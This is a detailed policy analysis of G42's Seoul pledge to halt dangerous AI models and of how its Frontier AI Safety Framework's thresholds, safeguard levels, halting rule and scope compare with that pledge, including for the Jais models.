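# G42's Seoul pledge to halt AI models whose risks exceed its thresholds

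## What G42 promised in Seoul and what it published

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle the severe risks of their most advanced models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was among the first companies to sign. It promised to set limits on risk, known as thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. In February 2025 G42 published its rules for doing this, the Frontier AI Safety Framework (the Framework).

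### The company

G42 is a holding group whose companies run data centres and develop AI models, including the Arabic language model Jais. It began in 2018 under the Royal Group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala took a stake in 2020, and the American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the board. When Silver Lake announced its investment, the other directors included the head of Mubadala and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. Five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft (2024) announced it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and had already said it would cut ties with Chinese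 hardware suppliers, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also plans to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster, inside a five-gigawatt UAE–US campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The site may change because the UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

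### Who signed, and what kind of promise it is

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen first signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the UAE. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, officials added more organisations to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty.

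Two of the first sixteen signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, come from Abu Dhabi and are easily confused. The institute is a research body within Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. It is not part of G42 and signed for itself. Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* describes a 2026 agreement in which the institute and Core42, a G42 company, dealt with each other as separate parties. What the institute has or has not published under the Seoul commitments therefore has no bearing on whether G42 has met its own.

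The commitments are voluntary. The text sets no penalty for breaking them and gives no outside body the power to check compliance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's release, but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the responsible British ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory rules, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

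The Seoul pledge set a deadline for one duty. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can at least check whether a company met that deadline and compare its framework with the Seoul text.

### Commitment IV

The text has eight numbered paragraphs. The fourth (Commitment IV) covers what a company does when a model turns out to be too dangerous. In the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it has three parts:

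1. Companies set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model or system poses risks that "meet or exceed the pre-defined thresholds".
2. These include processes to develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards.
3. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The condition for this is that "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

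The first two parts require a company to write something down. The third is a direct promise about conduct that holds whatever the company later puts in its framework. So if G42's Framework were weaker than Commitment IV, the Seoul promise would still apply, and the gap would be a flaw in the Framework.

The pledge is demanding in that it covers development as well as deployment, so keeping a dangerous model in-house is not enough. This seems right, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and staff can misuse it. But "they assess" leaves the judgement about residual risk to the company itself, and the text does not define "in the extreme". It is also not entirely clear whether a company must abandon the model for good or only pause. Bengio took the pledge to mean that companies would halt their models "until they can make them safe", which fits the text well enough, since the ban lasts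 as long as no adequate safeguard exists.

Commitment IV cannot work without the three paragraphs before it.

- Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks across its life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Under paragraph II, they set the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
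- Under paragraph III, they explain how they will find and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it).

A weakness in any of these can prevent a halt without a company openly breaking Commitment IV. If the company sets its threshold very high, or its tests miss what a model can do, the requirement to stop is never triggered.

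Paragraph II provides a partial check on this, since companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For G42 that has meant the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs G42's board, so the government's input is probably less of an outside check than it would be for most signatories. G42's home government could also change. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US export rule of July 2026, allows two UAE-based AI companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their licence-free status. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) named G42 and Core42 as the UAE companies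 that no longer need licences. If becoming a US company meant moving G42's headquarters to the US, the US government would become its home government under the Seoul text.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), to assign roles and resources to the commitments (VI), and to be publicly transparent about implementation (VII), except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether they follow their own framework (VIII), so a company could apparently comply by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

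The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The preamble lets companies change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publicly disclose the changes and their reasons. It describes these approaches as the ones detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, which include Commitment IV. Read literally, the clause therefore lets a signatory revise even its rule for halting, as long as it publicly discloses and explains the change. A more charitable reading is that only the methods may change, not the promise itself, but under either reading a signatory that made a change without disclosing it would breach the commitments.

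### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The meaning of a pledge like G42's depends on how the company defines a threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists several kinds, including risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

A risk threshold is a numerical limit on the risk itself, such as a cap on how likely or how severe a given harm may be. A hypothetical developer might rule out any model that adds more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack killing a thousand people.

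A capability threshold is an ability that could pose unacceptable risk without effective safeguards, such as guiding a person with no training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen.

The Seoul text lets signatories base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model operates, or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

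The choice between risk and capability thresholds matters for Commitment IV, because its wording fits risk thresholds much better. If a company estimates that a model's risk is above its limit, it can add safeguards and estimate the risk again. If the new estimate is still too high, the company stops. Safeguards don't usually bring a model back under a capability threshold. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen usually keeps that ability after its developer adds a filter, so it stays over the threshold even if the danger has fallen. The company therefore also needs a rule that specifies which safeguards are enough, and another for what happens if it doesn't have them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists a rule of the second kind, a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company can put appropriate safeguards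 in place.

Still, a good argument for capability thresholds is that testers can check them by giving a model a set of tasks and seeing whether it completes them. Estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder, and a company that wanted a low number could probably find assumptions to produce one. The drawback is that a capability threshold does not show how much risk the company is prepared to accept. The company makes that judgement when it chooses safeguards, where it is harder for an outsider to see.

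At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union stated an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies had the same deadline, so they could not count on a common standard when drafting their own thresholds.

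### The Framework's publication

G42 published the Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, meeting the deadline. In its announcement, G42 (2025) tied the document to the Seoul commitments and introduced a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance, safety protocols and incident response. The board's four members are all G42 executives: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that houses the group's suite of safety tests.

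G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report. It also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that G42 would set up basic security protocols in the first six months and complete the operational rollout within twelve, followed by continuous improvement. Counting from publication, the twelve months ended in February 2026.

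G42 credits METR and SaferAI, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, with insights that helped shape the Framework's approach to governance and risk mitigation. On its website, G42 calls this a collaboration. METR had already written a template for developers to adapt, in which more intensive testing for hazardous capabilities starts once certain stated conditions no longer hold. It is unclear how much of the Framework's final wording came from either group. The credit is G42's own statement and does not show that either group endorses the Framework, particularly as both have also examined the finished text from outside.

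G42 defines a Frontier Capability Threshold as a point at which a system's abilities make it risky enough to need "enhanced safeguards". Its two public summaries differ on which capabilities count. The press release mentions thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. The website lists only the first two as current, with autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". Neither summary lists chemistry, which the leaderboard measures.

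The definition ties a threshold to stronger safeguards, whereas Commitment IV ties it to a decision about whether to continue at all. The press release is closer to the definition. In it, G42 says it will add safeguards, modify the system's behaviour or limit deployment if a model approaches a threshold. Stopping development is not among these responses, although the Framework contains a sentence on halting.

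## What the Framework requires when a model reaches a threshold

The sentence on halting is on page 5 of the Framework, in the passage that sets the safeguards required at each threshold. It applies only after G42's own tests have found a model dangerous enough to reach a threshold. METR's *Common Elements* reproduces the main passages, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes most of the remaining text. Stelling, Murray and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI and confirm that SaferAI helped write the Framework.

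### How G42 tests a model

G42 promises to test models throughout their life, starting with preliminary evaluations on open-source and in-house benchmarks. For biology, the Framework names LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. For hacking, it names Cybench, a set of security competition problems, and eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find flaws in open-source software. G42 separately tests how well models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical molecules predict complex biological interactions. The in-house benchmarks probably include Inception's Safety Evaluation Suite, which, according to Fast Company Middle East, G42 used to build its public leaderboard.

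If a model scores below an outside model already known to be under the threshold, G42 presumes it is safe and doesn't evaluate it further. For other models, G42 runs in-depth evaluations if the preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities".

In the in-depth biology tests, a language model answers questions about developing biological weapons, and G42 compares the model's ability with that of experts. G42 also tests whether its biological and chemical models can help design harmful substances. The most informative test is a trial in which people attempt realistic but safe laboratory work, some with a language model's help and some without, because it measures what a person can do with the model. The Framework introduces this trial with the words "more ambitiously", so it seems to be a hope rather than a requirement. In the cybersecurity test, the model tries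 to break into sample secured targets in a safe environment.

These evaluations include elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. Without it, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless. The methods G42 lists are prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and giving the model tools. G42 also says it "may" test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This is a weak promise from the developer of Jais, because a model's skills and refusals can differ between languages.

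Stelling and colleagues point out that the Framework names benchmarks but doesn't give the level of accuracy that would cause concern. G42 therefore decides which scores are worrying, and it can do so after seeing the results.

G42 continues testing models after release and also monitors them to judge whether they have reached a threshold. At least every six months, staff must send internal reports of detailed results for the most advanced models to the Frontier AI Governance Board and G42's Executive Leadership Committee.

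### The two thresholds

A model reaches the biological threshold by "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon", for example through detailed advice, or by "facilitating the design of novel biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage". It reaches the cybersecurity threshold by "automating powerful cyber offensive operations against unsecured or secured targets" where this could do "critical damage".

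Neither definition has a baseline. In the policies that METR collected, Amazon counts only help that goes beyond public research and tools such as internet search, and OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A novice can already learn a good deal from textbooks, so one evaluator could credit the model with everything a novice achieves, and another only with what a search engine would not have provided.

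The biological definition also puts helping a novice make a known weapon on the same level as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, and G42 requires the same safeguards for both. OpenAI classes the first as a "High" capability and the second as "Critical". At the Critical level, its guideline is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

G42's cybersecurity threshold is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. It covers attacks on unsecured targets, while one of OpenAI's tests for a High capability refers to "reasonably hardened" ones. But G42's in-depth test uses only secured targets, so a model could fail it and still be able to attack large numbers of unprotected systems, which would put it over G42's threshold.

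### The four levels of safeguards

A model that reaches any threshold requires Deployment Mitigation Level (DML) 2 and Security Mitigation Level (SML) 2. DMLs protect against misuse of models that G42 has released to users, and SMLs protect against theft of model weights or sensitive data. The table summarises both scales. Red-teaming means having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A zero-trust system checks every access request, even from inside the company.

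| Level | DML: aim and main measures | SML: aim and main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic dangers. Model cards, channels for reporting incidents, staff security training. | No new safeguards against catastrophic dangers. G42 may release the model as open source. |
| 2 | Even a determined person cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Live filtering of prompts and answers, later review of stored conversations, robustness tests, phased release. | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups is highly unlikely. Role-based access, approved locations only, separated networks, internal and external red-teaming. |
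| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse. Real-time anomaly detection, encrypted data handling, red-teaming, phased release. | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe even from concerted, state-backed theft. Encrypted weights, approval by several people for sensitive operations, zero-trust access. |
| 4 | The model withstands concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse. Measures still to be defined. | The weights are safe from concerted, state-backed theft. Measures still to be defined. |

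The measures do not always match the aims. SML 2 is meant to make theft highly unlikely even for state-sponsored groups, but encryption of the weights appears only at SML 3. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, requires encrypted weights for high-risk models, one step below its top category. For deployment, red-teaming appears only at DML 3, although the robustness tests at DML 2 could include something similar. SML 4 has almost the same aim as SML 3 but leaves out algorithmic secrets, so its added value is unclear until G42 defines its measures.

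G42 must "achieve" a level, which could mean reaching the level's aim or putting the listed measures in place. A company could put every measure listed for SML 2 in place and still be an easy target for a capable intelligence service. Stelling and colleagues found no proof in the Framework that the measures at any level are enough to reach that level's aim.

A strength of the Framework is that the required levels "must be achieved before the capability threshold is reached", so G42 should have its defences in place before a dangerous model exists. To follow this rule, G42 has to know when a model is getting close to the threshold, but the Framework sets no early-warning score or safety margin.

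### The halting sentence and Commitment IV

Under the Framework, if G42 cannot achieve a necessary Deployment Mitigation Level (DML), "the model's deployment must be restricted". If it cannot achieve a necessary Security Mitigation Level (SML), "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

The first part of Commitment IV calls for explicit processes, and G42 has these, at least in outline. G42 tests whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that has reached one must meet two levels, and missing either has a consequence. But as Stelling and colleagues note, G42 has no procedure for carrying out a pause or for withdrawing a model that is already in use.

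The second part of the pledge allows a company to continue only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. G42 instead checks whether it has met a required safeguard level. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, filters that meet DML 2 might leave little risk in a model with a few hundred vetted users but much more in one with fifty million users, even though both models require the same level.

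G42 has a reasonable defence. DML 2 aims to stop even a determined person from reliably getting weapons advice from a model, which is close to limiting residual risk, because little danger from public misuse would remain. DML 2 also allows full deployment of new frontier models only after "exhaustive risk assessments", and the Seoul text lets companies base their thresholds on safeguards. The defence works if achieving a level means reaching its aim, but not if it only means installing the listed measures, because G42 could do that without assessing how much risk remains.

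The third part of the pledge is a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards fail. The Framework splits this promise into two narrower ones.

"Restricted" is the weaker of the two verbs. It would cover a complete ban on deployment, a release to selected customers, or a cap on the number of users. Other companies made more specific commitments in the policies that METR collected. Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has added appropriate safeguards. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The Abu Dhabi news outlet Aletihad reports that G42 may limit deployment when a model merely approaches a threshold, which suggests that the company treats restriction as a matter of degree.

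Other evidence supports a stronger reading. The word "must" means that G42 cannot simply release the model as planned. G42's passage on incidents mentions "restricting access to the model either externally, internally or both", which shows that a restriction can apply to the company's own staff. METR lists the sentence among its examples of conditions for halting deployment as well as development. Still, G42 could have explicitly promised not to deploy, as Amazon did. The safest reading is that G42 has promised something less than full release and will decide for itself how much to restrict access.

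Missing a DML also does not stop development. Stelling and colleagues argue that G42 should pause development when it misses any required level. But Commitment IV applies only if safeguards fail, and keeping a model in-house is a safeguard. If G42 withholds a model from all outside users and protects its weights well, the remaining risk may be low enough for development to continue under the Seoul text too. Developers may also need to keep training a model to make it refuse dangerous requests.

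That argument has some merit, but it holds only if the restriction is total. It also doesn't account for misuse by staff, because the DMLs apply only to "products deployed externally". Nothing prevents G42 from making the model more capable while its filters still fail, and the added capability would probably make the filters harder to fix.

The security rule is firmer, since "paused" has a fairly clear meaning. The pause covers "capabilities development", so safety work can continue, which seems sensible. But it applies only to "the model" and does not address existing weights, which could be stolen during the pause. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further on both points. If Anthropic could not secure a model adequately even with interim measures, it would delete the weights and would not train other models of comparable or greater ability until its security was good enough.

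### Who decides that a level "cannot be achieved"

The Framework's sentence on halting does not specify who makes the decision. The most likely decision-maker is the Frontier AI Governance Board, which reviews risk assessments and "escalation decisions", regularly checks the most capable models for compliance and reports serious breaches to the Executive Leadership Committee. Both bodies are internal, as is normal among AI developers, but other developers specify who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes the final decision on deployment, and at Cohere the chief scientist does.

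G42 will seek advice from outside experts "as deemed appropriate". The Framework gives the example of getting their input on test plans or results before a decision to deploy. It does not mention seeking outside advice before deciding whether to pause development.

The word "cannot" is another problem. A team six months late with its security work would say that it has not achieved SML 2 yet, and few teams would ever report that they cannot achieve it. Taken alone, the word would let G42 put off a pause for as long as somebody was still working on the problem. The timing rule largely closes this gap, because it requires the level to be in place before the model reaches the threshold. The two provisions make the most sense together if "cannot be achieved" means "cannot be achieved before the model reaches the threshold". G42 could remove the doubt by writing "has not been achieved".

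### What happens to the threshold afterwards

Once a model has reached a threshold, G42 "will update this Framework to define a more advanced threshold" that requires stronger safeguards, such as DML 3 and SML 3. The new threshold is added to the existing one, and nothing in the rule cancels the old threshold or lowers its safeguards. The wording therefore does not support reading the rule as permission for G42 to move the line whenever a model crosses it.

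This may be less reassuring in practice, because G42 will write the new threshold when it already has a model past the old one and knows how that model scores. It will have a commercial reason to set the new threshold above that score, so that DML 2 and SML 2 are still enough. The Governance Board proposes changes to the Framework and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them, so no one outside G42 has to agree.

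The rule also has no deadline, and G42 does not have to stop development while it drafts the new threshold. A model could keep improving during that time with no higher threshold to limit it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem by asking signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. G42 could do the same now, since it has already described DML 3 and SML 3 and still has to define only the capabilities that would require them. G42's download page mentions no later version of the Framework, so there is no public sign that the company has ever used the rule.

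### A hypothetical example

Suppose G42 trains a new language model that scores 83% on WMDP-Bio, while the best outside model known to be under the biological threshold scores 75% (both figures are invented). G42 cannot presume that its model is safe, so it begins in-depth evaluations.

After fine-tuning to remove refusals, the model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions on weapons development, while experts answer 66% correctly. In a laboratory trial, 11 of 20 beginners complete a safe stand-in procedure with the model's help, and 3 of 20 complete it without. The Governance Board concludes that the model has reached the threshold. It could perhaps have concluded otherwise, because the Framework does not specify how large the difference must be.

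G42 must now have DML 2 and SML 2 in place. To check DML 2, it asks testers to get around the filters, and they obtain useful weapons advice in 30 of 1,000 attempts. Reviewers could disagree about whether a determined person can "reliably" obtain advice at that rate. An attacker who can try a hundred times a day would expect about three successes a day, so the person probably can, which would mean G42 has missed DML 2. A more lenient board might decide that G42 has met the level because 97% of attempts failed.

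The table shows what follows in each case. The entries for Commitment IV assume that G42 has no other safeguards that would lower the risk.

| | SML 2 met | SML 2 not met |
|---|---|---|
| **DML 2 met** | **Framework:** G42 may develop and deploy, and must define a higher threshold.<br>**Commitment IV:** G42 may develop and deploy only if it assesses that residual risk stays below the threshold. | **Framework:** G42 must pause capabilities development. The halting sentence has no rule on deployment.<br>**Commitment IV:** G42 may neither develop nor deploy if the risk of theft keeps the total above the threshold. |
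| **DML 2 not met** | **Framework:** G42 must restrict deployment. It may continue development.<br>**Commitment IV:** G42 may not deploy. It may continue development only if the risk from the unreleased model stays below the threshold. | **Framework:** G42 must restrict deployment and pause capabilities development.<br>**Commitment IV:** G42 may neither develop nor deploy. |

The two texts are most alike when G42 misses both levels. They then differ only in whether deployment is restricted or ruled out. When G42 misses only DML 2, they agree if it keeps the model entirely in-house and the risk there is low enough. They differ if G42 treats a release to, say, forty corporate customers as a sufficient restriction while the risk is still above the threshold.

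The largest gap appears when the filters work but the security is inadequate. Under the halting sentence, G42 would have to stop improving the model but could keep selling access to it. This would be unsafe because the Framework's deployment safeguards rest on the assumption that nobody has breached the security of G42's development environment. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without G42's filters. G42 could reply that a model with inadequate security never really meets DML 2, so it would restrict deployment too. That would be a sound policy, but the halting sentence does not require it.

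## Which models the pledge covers

The rules on restricting and pausing bind G42 only for models within the Framework's scope. G42 builds most of its language models with partners and also runs other developers' models for customers, so it is not always clear which models fall within that scope.

G42 describes the scope in a few phrases, none of which names a model, a minimum size or an amount of computing power. It tests "our models" for dangerous abilities, but "a given G42 model" needs no further testing if its benchmark scores are low enough. The Frontier AI Governance Board checks the "most capable models" for compliance. The safeguards against misuse apply to "products deployed externally", a limit that The National's *G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation risks* (2025) also reported.

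The Framework covers any model G42 trains by itself, throughout the model's life, whether or not G42 releases it. The wording leaves open whether a subsidiary's model is "ours", how the Framework applies when a partner does half the work, and whether another developer's model becomes a G42 product when G42 sells access to it.

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) suggests that the pledge covers subsidiaries' models. It describes a single internal review committee that evaluates AI systems for "all G42 companies" and a new Model Repository that tracks "all models being developed by G42". It would be odd if "our models" in the Framework covered less than the group's other policies do. G42 could remove most of the doubt by publishing the names of the models in the repository.

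In the same document, G42 describes the Framework as governing "our frontier AI models", but the Framework is better read as covering every language model G42 develops, while sparing the weaker ones most of the testing. A strict reading would exclude any model well behind the leaders, as the Seoul definition does. But the rule on low benchmark scores deals with weaker models and would have little purpose if they were already outside the Framework. G42's remark that it may test Arabic and Hindi models in those languages also suggests a wider scope. Its Arabic model, Jais, is not at the frontier. A joint release by G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2025) also mentions a Hindi model, NANDA.

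G42 also requires a general risk assessment before development starts, including for weaker models. If the team cannot reduce an excessive risk, "the project does not proceed". This stopping rule is plainer than the Framework's, but it applies before anyone can measure what the model can do.

### Jais and its versions

Jais is a family of Arabic–English language models. Inception, the G42 company that builds models, has developed it with Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, and for some versions with MBZUAI. The table draws on two Inception model cards, *Jais 13B* and *Jais Family Model Card*, and on the technical report *Jais 2* (2025). Sizes are the number of weights in each model, in millions (M) or billions (B).

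| Release | Named developers | Size | Starting point | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B, 2023 | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | 13B | Trained from scratch | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Jais family, 2024 | Inception, Cerebras | 20 models, 590M to 70B | Some from scratch, others from Meta's Llama 2 | Open |
| Jais 2, December 2025 | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | 8B and 70B | Trained from scratch | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |

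A 30B version also appeared in November 2023, according to miclchen's *Could G42 become a frontier AI developer?*, an AI-written analysis labelled "not verified".

There is good evidence that Jais is a G42 model. MBZUAI's (2025) announcement of Jais 2 listed "Inception (a G42 company)" first among the developers. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the government's press office, titled its announcement of the previous generation *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI models*. Middle East AI News' *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models* reported that Inception's job is to drive model development for the whole group. G42 also lists adding 14 billion Arabic tokens (short pieces of text) to Jais among the achievements of one of its training programmes.

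Joint development seems a weak reason to exclude Jais 2 from the Framework, because excluding joint work would leave out nearly all of G42's language models. Someone could still argue that Jais 2 is a university model with a G42 contributor, since its technical report appeared in MBZUAI's own series and the safety instruction written for the model lists MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception as its makers, but not G42.

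The Jais team tested Jais 2 on three Arabic safety benchmarks. One has about 2,700 general questions and 3,100 on the Arab world, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers. The 70B model answered 82.8% of the general questions safely and gave 469 unsafe answers. Some of the regional scoring measures political tact more than danger. One criterion for questions on regional disputes is whether the answer will "confirm the country's narrative".

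These tests measure how often a model refuses or answers carefully, not whether it has the dangerous abilities that the Framework's thresholds describe. The team also tested Jais 2 on poetry, translation, Islamic law and dream interpretation, but published no results on the four biology and hacking benchmarks that G42 names in the Framework. G42 may have run them privately.

### The presumption rule

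G42 may not have needed to do much more, because it presumes a model is safe if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists such comparisons among the common types of assessment.

The reasoning is that if somebody has tested an outside model thoroughly and found it safe enough, a G42 model that does worse on simpler tests of the same subject is probably safe enough too. This works if scores on the simpler tests rise and fall with dangerous ability, which is plausible for two general chatbots but less so for a model with special training in biology.

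METR's template for developers behind the frontier sets stricter conditions than G42's. It exempts a model from intensive testing only if the model scores "substantially lower" than both the frontier models of an earlier date and human experts, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. G42 requires only a lower score, so a one-point gap, which could be due to chance, seems to be enough.

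Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time. G42's rule largely avoids this because the outside model must itself be below the threshold, so leading models can no longer serve as comparisons once they exceed it.

Applying the rule to Jais 2 requires some guesswork because the model has no public scores on the relevant benchmarks. The Jais 2 report does compare the 70B model's percentage scores on general tests with those of two older open-weight models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

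| Test | Jais 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 75.5 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.3 | 78.7 | 68.8 |
| Average of 12 English tests | 66.6 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| ArabicMMLU (knowledge, in Arabic) | 79.8 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

Jais 2 scores lower than Llama 3.1 70B on English knowledge tests, so it would probably also score lower on a biology test like WMDP-Bio. If evaluators had found Llama 3.1 70B to be definitively below the biological threshold, that lower score would let G42 skip the in-depth evaluation of Jais 2. If the comparison were with Qwen2.5, whether G42 could skip the evaluation could depend on which tests count as relevant, because Jais 2 scores lower on knowledge and mathematics but slightly higher on the overall average.

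The Arabic row is more worrying because Jais 2 beats both models there by about six points, so a comparison in English could miss the language in which Jais is strongest. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that tests for weapons and hacking capabilities are concentrated in English, and that safety can get worse in other languages. G42 says only that it "may" test in Arabic, so it could apply the presumption rule without an Arabic test.

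Even so, G42's decision to exempt Jais 2 from the in-depth tests was probably reasonable. Anyone looking for help with a weapon could already download a model with more relevant knowledge, and G42 would probably learn little from an expensive laboratory trial with human volunteers. But outsiders cannot check the exemption because they don't know which outside model G42 used for the comparison or how both models scored.

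### The X-Risks Leaderboard

G42 already had a place to publish such scores, its X-Risks Leaderboard, which covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. According to Fast Company Middle East, the leaderboard was meant to help put the Framework into practice. If it listed Jais alongside well-studied outside models, anyone could see whether the presumption rule applied.

It is unclear which models the X-Risks Leaderboard ranks, what they scored, or whether G42 still maintains it. The page on AI evaluation in G42's October 2025 transparency report presents AraGen, a leaderboard for Arabic writing tasks, and MEDIC, which covers medical models, but leaves out the X-Risks Leaderboard. Two months later the Jais team reported its AraGen results prominently and gave no X-Risks scores. These omissions suggest that G42 may have abandoned the leaderboard, though they don't prove it. Either way, the leaderboard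 is not reliable evidence that Jais is below the thresholds.

### Once the weights are public

The presumption rule matters more for Jais than it would for a model kept on G42's own servers, because G42 cannot take back a download. The Framework allows open-source release only at its lowest security level, so by publishing the weights of Jais 2, G42 in effect treated the model as below both thresholds. The Framework offers little remedy if that judgement was wrong.

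G42 could pause Inception's work on making Jais 2 more capable, but anyone with a copy could continue training it, as the Apache licence allows. Restricting deployment would work for the Jais chat app, which the developers could close or filter, but would not affect copies on other people's computers.

Many safeguards also no longer apply once a model is downloaded. The Jais team wrote a safety instruction against helping with weapons, toxic agents or cyberattacks, among other things, but a person running the model at home can leave it out. With the instruction, the 70B model's share of safe answers rose from 82.8% to 88% on general questions and exceeded 99% on both sets of regional scores.

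G42 has also introduced "flow-down requirements", conditions on outside parties who obtain its models that may limit how they use them. These could work well in a contract with a hospital or a bank, but someone who downloads Jais has signed no such contract. G42 can therefore effectively apply the pledge to an open-weight model only before release, which is a good reason to test such a model more thoroughly than the presumption rule requires.

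### Models built with partners

Among the jointly built models, it is harder to tell whether the pledge covers K2 Think than Jais. MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025, but their release credits its development to MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras then announced a larger version, K2 Think V2, with 70 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). MBZUAI's model card, *K2 Think V2*, includes an instruction telling the model that MBZUAI created it.

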